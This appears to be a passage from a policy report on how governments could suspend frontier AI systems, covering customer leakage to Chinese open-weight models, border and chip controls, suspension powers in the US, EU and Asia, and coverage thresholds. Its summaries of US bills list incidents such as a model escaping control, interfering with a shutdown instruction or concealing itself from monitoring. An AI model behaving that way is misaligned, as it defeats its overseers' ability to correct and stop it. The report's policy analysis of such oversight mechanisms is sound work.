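Graylin and Rosenwasser think that withdrawing American models drives customers to Chinese ones, but they reject the claim that regulating AI at home cedes the market to an unregulated China. Chinese law requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. An industry-wide suspension has elements of both cases, because it is a domestic safety measure that also cuts off customers.

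China's rules make it harder to argue that any American restriction amounts to unilateral disarmament, but they do not suggest that Beijing would halt its companies if Washington halted American ones. Hajdari notes that the required reviews do not cover changes made after release, and that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training. As of July, Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

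Many of the people who warn about leakage would benefit from being believed. Abiri thinks the race argument survives because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians like a simple story. Z.ai was selling a product when it warned that American models could disappear. Anthropic, on the other side of the chip dispute, also has an interest. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, it urged tighter export controls in July, which would hold back its competitors. These interests do not change the measured lag or OpenRouter's token counts, but they are a reason to doubt the prediction that lost customers will never return, which rests largely on what sellers and commentators have said.

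## The view that a domestic stop needs controls at the border

Supporters of the middle view expect customers to switch to foreign providers during a suspension and want the government to limit this. They think a domestic stop can work if border measures impose the same restriction or cost on foreign providers, or if chip export controls leave those providers without the computing power to take on many more customers.

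At least one suspension bill has no such measure for open-weight models. Ted Lieu said his AI Kill Switch Act would not affect these models as written (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem", because a developer can't repair a model that other people have already downloaded and changed.

### Barring foreign services

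The most direct border measure bars foreign providers from serving users in the country unless they meet the same conditions as domestic ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a permanent version, in which any model, Chinese or American, might have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. During a suspension, no covered model would qualify. If a provider with no office or paying subscribers in the country ignores the rule, the government must order internet companies to block the service, and governments differ widely in how well they can do that.

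A government can also act through the companies that connect users with a foreign provider. An order to Apple and Google could remove a foreign chatbot from their app stores, and an order to banks and card networks could stop subscriptions. Both measures bind a few large companies, so they are fairly easy to enforce. But people could still open the chatbot's website in a browser, and blocking payments would not stop them from using free services.

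US officials have also considered using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing the Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The case of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests that it might not. Zhipu is already on the list, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. Yet Just Security reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and downloading a free model doesn't involve sending the company anything.

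### Foreign models on domestic computers

If a government blocks a foreign AI service, domestic data centres can still run the same company's open-weight models. For large models, the government could impose legal requirements on the cloud companies that host them. Axios reports that in 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Such an order would have affected Airbnb, which told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers.

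*Governing Through the Cloud* describes how cloud companies could keep records of who uses their computers, verify customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who breaks the rules, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering laws. From billing and basic technical data, they could probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job takes. They can't check more detailed properties, such as what data a model learned from, without access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company knows which models it offers itself, but it might not know which model a customer has loaded onto rented chips.

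The scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because work could otherwise move abroad. The paper adds that foreign buyers, including governments, may avoid American cloud companies that monitor customers for the US government.

Limits on the businesses that use foreign models would also cover companies that run the models on their own hardware. The US government has begun with its own agencies. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, and to remove those already on their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A Senate defence bill would go further by barring the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, as well as "derivative models" that others have made from them by further training, compression or merging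 (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

Such limits are most likely to fail with derivative models. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a model is harder to find because a business can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Reuters reported in September that even a US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

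The table extends the invented example from the start, in which 70 of 100 suspended units of use move to foreign suppliers. It assumes that 15 of those units come from customers abroad and that both measures work perfectly. It also assumes that when the government bars foreign services, half of the domestic users who lose them switch to foreign open-weight models on rented domestic computers, and the rest stop.

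| Invented figures, in units of use | No border measures | Foreign services barred | Cloud hosting barred too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers abroad using foreign services | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Home users of foreign services | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign open-weight models on rented domestic computers | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Foreign open-weight models on users' own computers | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Use that stops | 30 | 45 | 75 |
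| Leakage rate | 70% | 55% | 25% |

Barring services alone reduces leakage much less than barring both services and hosting, because users switch to whichever remains available. Rules for domestic users don't affect the 15 units from customers abroad. To reduce that part of the leakage, a government has to limit what foreign suppliers can provide or persuade other governments to stop too.

### Limiting foreign computing power

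Running a model takes chips, so a foreign provider that gains millions of users overnight needs spare computing power or has to turn some of them away. Export controls bind chipmakers and data centres, which are easier to inspect than software. The Commerce Department's November rule tightens controls on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

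Chip controls work slowly. They don't affect chips that are already abroad or those that China makes itself, so they would do little during a 30-day suspension unless they had been in force for years. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers have no further control over weights once they are published, and chip controls don't affect those weights either. A suspension of services would also free up domestic chips, because the suspended companies would no longer need them to serve customers. Cloud companies could rent those chips to people running foreign open-weight models, so chip controls need to be combined with a rule on hosting.

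Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, drafted in March 2026, is the clearest attempt to combine a domestic freeze with export controls. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Those laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's gains with the public and let communities reject data centres. Meanwhile, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws.

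The freeze is much weaker than a suspension order because existing data centres would keep running, so customers would have little immediate reason to switch providers. The export ban is very broad. Few countries, if any, have laws like those the bill describes, so the ban would apply to allies as well as China. It would stop foreign companies from using American chips to expand while American companies could not expand, but it would also encourage all the countries it covers to buy chips elsewhere.

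### A common stop

If other governments suspended the same class of systems at the same time, customers in any country would have fewer providers to switch to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that a halt must eventually be global. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. An internationally coordinated halt on frontier AI would follow and last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher rate this as the safest of four possible futures, though they acknowledge it would be difficult to carry out.

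Their argument concerns AI that could escape human control and cause human extinction. If one country kept developing such AI, it could undo everyone else's restraint. A short suspension of a few dangerous products would need only the countries with close substitutes to join. Most of those substitutes are Chinese, however, so a group of American allies could not cut off the supply on its own.

Even the allies might be hard to recruit. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, a US programme to build a bloc around American AI and chips. But they signed up to buy American technology, so they may not agree to give it up. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models after the June order against Anthropic. Under the MATCH Act, a bill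 on chip controls, US officials would first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions and then close any remaining gaps alone, partly through rules that cover foreign-made goods, according to the House Select Committee on China.

China might restrict supply for its own reasons. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such limits would reduce the shift to foreign providers during a US suspension, even without US border controls, although people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

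### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The United States seriously debated several of these measures in July 2026. Officials had considered the Entity List, the hosting order, supply-chain rules and a security advisory the year before, but colleagues opposed to regulation had blocked them all. An interagency panel later approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

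Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the debate. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology this way, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that senior officials also discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with the developers. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their market position.

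Opponents answered with two public letters, which the Atlantic Council quotes. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on 22 July that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued that open-weight models keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands and may be one of the most important paths to safety.

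The government had 11 days to put a rule into effect before Moonshot published K3's weights for download on 27 July, but it had made no decision by then. A country that plans to use border measures in an emergency would probably need to prepare them beforehand.

The administration then backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for reviewing advanced models explicitly excludes released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The DeepSeek order, which covers only federal agencies, is dated 24 July, the same day as Nvidia's letter, but the government did not publish it until October. In November, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose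 Chinese AI use* (2026). The government had still not restricted Chinese open-weight models in the commercial market.

The dispute is an imperfect guide to what would happen during a suspension, because American models were still on sale and officials were mainly worried about theft, security flaws and dependence on China. If American models were suspended, businesses would lose more from a ban on Chinese ones and would presumably resist it more strongly. But it would be harder to portray the ban as a favour to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the same order would have shut down their products.

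### Objections and replies

In the table, border measures cut the leakage rate from 70% to 25% by raising the amount of use that stops from 30 units to 75. Home users bear most of that loss. Supporters can reply that a suspension is temporary and that weaker domestic models could stay on sale. A government could also restrict foreign models only in critical places such as power grids and defence systems. That would stop less use, but Just Security calls the boundary unstable because a startup's code can later reach a defence contractor.

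Free expression is a stronger objection to rules about downloading than to rules about services. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council wants regulators to pursue conduct such as fraud and theft instead of banning code, and compares the proposed bans to the 1990s fight over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case from that fight, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read. A government could avoid much of the problem by restricting commercial hosting and sales while leaving people free to publish and study weights, but it would then have to tolerate private copies.

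Trade law is less of an obstacle if the rule treats domestic and foreign providers alike. World Trade Organization rules on services generally require a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened, with exceptions for public order and national security. A government that has already suspended its own companies' models therefore has a better defence than one that bans only Chinese models. But equal treatment may not stop users from switching to foreign models. Testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, so an order limited to the most dangerous hacking models might not cover it. If the government lowered the threshold to include K3, it would also have to suspend more domestic models.

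Fear of retaliation has already influenced US policy, as the delay in listing DeepSeek shows. After the US government published its DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If Beijing responded by withholding Chinese models, it would help the suspension. But it could also retaliate against unrelated American exports, and a US government would have to weigh that harm against the danger that led it to suspend its own companies.

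## Which governments can order AI systems suspended

A government needs the legal power to make companies stop if it wants to impose a domestic suspension, with or without border measures. As of December 2026, several governments can order an individual company to suspend or withdraw an AI system. An industry-wide suspension would require many such orders at once, or a new statute covering a whole class of systems.

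Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, executive orders, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian requirement concerns labelling and has little to do with danger. A provider must revoke the licence of any business that removes a system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but everyone else can keep using the system.

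Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. The system was stopped in 241 of them, including 58 in which a government agency gave the order. In 632 of the other cases, a stop was possible but a necessary element was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal authority. That result depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For AI agents, the missing element was usually technical.

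The survey leaves out laws that cover more than AI, but governments used such laws in the two best-known cases. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 relied on export controls, and Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT relied on data-protection law. The table compares these powers with the EU's AI Act and two bills in the US Congress.

| Power | Status | Who gives the order | Finding required | Time limit | Maximum penalty |
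|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy requires a licence | None | $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations |
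| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already happened | None | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU data-protection law | In force | National data-protection authority | The service breaks data-protection rules | None | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |

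### Export controls in the United States

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut out everyone else too because it could not sort its users by nationality. According to Perez, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. US export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain how the directive could cover foreign staff in the United States.

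Export controls are poorly suited to suspending an AI system for safety reasons. They restrict foreigners' access, so a company that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans. Dangerous use in the United States would then continue, while customers abroad would lose the service and could switch to a foreign rival. Export law may also not cover a model that stays on its developer's servers, and a court might have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

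Export controls can cover a whole class of systems without a new statute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule could bind every American frontier developer at once, but only in their dealings with foreigners.

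Companies would find such controls hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had weighed the evidence badly.

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed ten days before the directive, gives the government no new power to stop a model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the order sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section on the framework authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".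 It doesn't say whether a company that refuses to take part would face consequences, and Arnold & Porter thinks this leaves agencies room to create incentives.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had still not published it. Trump and six companies signed an accord in September that recommends audits and internal controls, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

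### Two bills before Congress

Members of the House introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before anyone had been hurt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk must be "present or impending".

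The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding stating its factual basis and reasons. If the provisional order lasted its full term, the two orders together could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to the federal district court in Washington, but no court could halt a provisional order before a final one replaced it.

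The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a "covered incident". These incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so the government could not use it in the example at the start, where the only evidence of danger comes from tests. The exclusion could also cause disputes about real incidents. For example, OpenAI could argue that the July attack on Hugging Face is excluded because the agents involved were part of an internal test.

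The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a working way to shut their systems down, and would require the government to check by audit or inspection that they had obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act would not require such checks, but it is the only one of the two bills that could halt training or send individuals to prison. Fines alone might not deter the largest companies, because a company that earned more from a suspended model than it owed in fines might prefer to pay. A fine of $10 million a day comes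 to about $3.7 billion a year, and one of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion.

The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly provided otherwise. This would prevent the government from using export controls instead to impose an industry-wide order on those grounds.

Neither bill seems close to passing. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, and the AI Kill Switch Act to a cybersecurity subcommittee. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted the committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, according to an August report (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached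 the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and legislative activity to rise sharply. But the firm counts 256 Democratic seats in the House, well short of the 290 needed to override a veto, so a suspension law would need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support. The FRONTIER Act already has sponsors from both parties.

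### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission could give the same order to American, Chinese and French companies, and most of the companies affected would be foreign. At least on paper, the EU would not need a separate measure to block foreign models.

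The power covers a model's availability in the EU, so it would not stop a company from training its next model in Texas or serving customers in Brazil. Perez adds that the Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but does not give any public authority the power to use it.

National authorities have separate powers over individual AI systems. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they can give its operator up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw it, then restrict it themselves. Once the Commission finds one country's restriction justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. Authorities can also demand changes to a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act.

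Data-protection law offers a faster route. It lets a national authority impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data, which a consumer chatbot can hardly avoid processing. The Italian authority used this power against OpenAI in March 2023 and against DeepSeek in January 2025. It objected to how both companies handled personal data and, in OpenAI's case, to the lack of age checks. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might not raise either of these objections.

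The Italian authority could act alone in 2023 partly because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. A company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the authority in the country where that headquarters is located, which for many American companies is Ireland. Authorities in other EU countries can step in only in urgent cases, for up to three months.

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under its 2023 regulation on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Under a 2026 regulation on AI companions, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop its service, and regulators can order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections.

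China's 2023 regulation also covers services offered from abroad. The country's internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical and other necessary measures" against them, so China already has a legal basis for blocking foreign substitutes during a suspension. Every public-facing service must register before launch, so the regulator knows which domestic companies it would have to order to stop.

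South Korea has the broadest emergency power in Perez's survey. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown from an AI system's developer, provider or user to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no single agency is responsible and companies don't have to build the shutdown function. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

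Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for an incident. That power lasts through a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

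Many other countries have no comparable law. Perez lists Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among those without a binding AI statute as of July 2026. Their governments may be able to use other laws, as Italy did, but allies that wanted to join a joint suspension could lose weeks working out how.

### Separate orders for each company

Most of these powers apply to one provider or one system at a time. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to name the developer and the models it covered, and describe the conduct that created the danger. By default, it would also cover modified versions of those models. It would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade it, but not a rival with a similar model.

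Suspending the four companies in the earlier example could therefore mean four hearings. The company whose model did best in the tests could argue that its model posed no imminent risk. If it won, it could take customers from the rivals still offline.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent the Secretary from setting a common restart date, because the Secretary must lift each order once that developer has met its conditions. Companies suspended on the same day under parallel orders could therefore restart at different times.

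A statute could suspend a whole class of AI systems directly, without a separate finding about each developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, comes closest, since its pause on advanced AI development would apply to every developer. But the pause is aimed at development, so customers could presumably keep using existing services. Congress could also let an agency suspend a class of systems during an emergency, with one finding for the class and a common restart date.

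The US Federal Aviation Administration used such a power in March 2019, when it barred US airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX and everyone else from flying it in US airspace. It acted days after the model's second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause, and allowed the aircraft to fly again only after specified repairs. Those aircraft all shared one manufacturer's design, but four AI companies' models might have the same dangerous ability without sharing a defect that a single repair could fix.

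### What courts would examine

A US court would first ask whether the statute allowed the order. Since 2024, federal courts have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. An agency that read a power over one company as a power over a whole industry would therefore run a considerable risk of losing in court.

The court would then look at the evidence. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, and a federal court in Louisiana blocked it. According to Perez, the judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. If the government suspended four companies' AI models after testing only one company's, the other three would have the same objection. The government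 would have a much stronger case if it had tested all four.

A suspension does not necessarily end when the government loses in court. The Interior Department withdrew its first order and issued a second with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order. An AI company that sued might still return to the market between two orders, while rivals that had not sued remained suspended.

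To get a court to block a suspension order quickly, a company must usually show that it is likely to win its case and likely to suffer harm that money can't repair. Permanently losing customers can count as such harm, so the evidence companies use to warn that customers will switch to foreign providers would also help them in court. The judge must weigh that harm against the public interest, which would favour the government if it had good evidence that the system was dangerous.

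European courts would ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. The Commission might have to explain why it withdrew a model from everyone instead of limiting its most dangerous functions or restricting it to approved users.

Courts generally require less justification from a legislature than from an agency. Congress need not prove that every system in a class is dangerous, and courts usually uphold an economic regulation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. If a company persuaded a court that a suspension restricted free speech, the government would have to justify it more fully, and a suspension that covered many harmless systems would be harder to defend.

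## Deciding which AI systems an order covers

An order's definition of a covered system determines how much AI use the order stops and how much moves abroad, because customers can switch to any domestic model the definition excludes.

Governments and legislators have used at least six kinds of test, and each puts some systems on the wrong side of the line.

| Test | Example | What it covers needlessly | What it misses |
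|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act, 10<sup>26</sup> in the FRONTIER Act | Large models with no dangerous skill | Smaller models that gain ability after training |
| Training cost | $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act | Expensive but harmless models | Dangerous models that were cheap to train |
| Developer's revenue | $500 million a year from covered systems, also in the AI Kill Switch Act | Harmless models from big sellers | Young laboratories and those that sell nothing |
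| Measured capability | Classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14,409 | Tools that defenders need | Skills that nobody tested |
| Kind of use | The EU's stricter rules for AI in hiring and education | Safe systems in a listed use | Dangerous uses outside the list |
| Named model | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Harmless uses of the named model | A rival's model with the same skill |

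### Training compute

The activity an order stops limits how it can define the AI systems it covers. An order that bars new training runs has to rely on compute or cost, which a developer can estimate in advance, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. An order that halts sales can use test results because the model already exists.

However, compute is a poor guide to danger. A developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a video generator that can't write attack code. *Beyond Training* also cites research that lists four ways to build a very capable model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model do more computing for each answer. The last needs no extra training. In the paper's illustration, a skill that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model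 that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but not the computing a model does when it answers.

A government would also have to trust the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing thresholds rely on numbers that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

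A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, of which 81 would also exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold to limit the number of models covered, but only Congress could lower it if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

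### The $100 million line in operations

The AI Kill Switch Act covers any AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States". The price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, gives a rough idea of where that line falls:

operations = ($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × operations per second

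At $3.38 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 29.6 million hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the total is about 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Price per H100-hour | Type of price | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | Amazon's list price in 2023 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $5.97 | Amazon's prepaid price, October 2026 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
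| $3.38 | Median advertised price, August 2026 | 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $1.49 | Cheap marketplaces, July 2026 | 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| $1.00 | Hypothetical | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The speed is realistic. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, each H100 ran at 380 to 430 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles that maximum, so at the same efficiency every figure in the right-hand column would double.

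The price is much less certain. The median of $3.38 comes from GetDeploying, a comparison site that tracks 48 cloud companies. The highest price in the table, $7.50, is out of date. The cloud software company emma (2026) gives it as roughly what Amazon charged in 2023, and the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97. The $1.49 price, from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), is real but probably not available for a large training run. Spending $100 million at that price over 90 days would take about 31,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that even 64 were hard to find in early 2026.

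SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also points out that companies rent most computing power on negotiated contracts of six months or more, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what they pay. Its survey found that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That rise would have lowered the threshold from 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A model that took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have been exempt in October and covered in March.

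Over several years, though, computing usually gets cheaper, which raises the computing threshold. If the price halves, the threshold doubles, and a dangerous model can fall below it and no longer be covered. The bill leaves the price to the Secretary of Homeland Security and does not specify which chip or contract length to use, or whether failed experiments count. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year and could correct such errors then, but a company near the threshold might not know whether the law applied to it.

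### Revenue, capability and use

A revenue test spares small companies the cost of complying, but a small company can build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against general tests of company size for this reason, giving DeepSeek as an example. Such tests can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, according to the report.

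An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced version relies more on spending, defining a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman from Florida, said this would limit the bill to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But these thresholds only determine which developers must publish safety plans and undergo audits. An emergency order could go to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

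Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Under Executive Order 14,409, agencies must develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, which makes it hard for developers to tell whether they are covered. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, calls this definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. In October, Conner still listed which models are covered as one of the framework's open questions.

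Capability tests have an advantage over compute-based criteria for border measures. Officials can run the tests on any foreign model they can access, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, but they may have no way to learn how much compute a Chinese developer used.

A test based on use would forbid only certain tasks, so most customers could keep using the model. But the provider would have to monitor what people do with the model and guess why. This would be hard because an engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software may send almost the same requests as a criminal looking for flaws in someone else's.

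### Named models and their copies

The June order named its targets. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government's letter to Anthropic cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, although Perez found no published legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Such a rule would cover a class of models and let other developers know in advance whether theirs were included.

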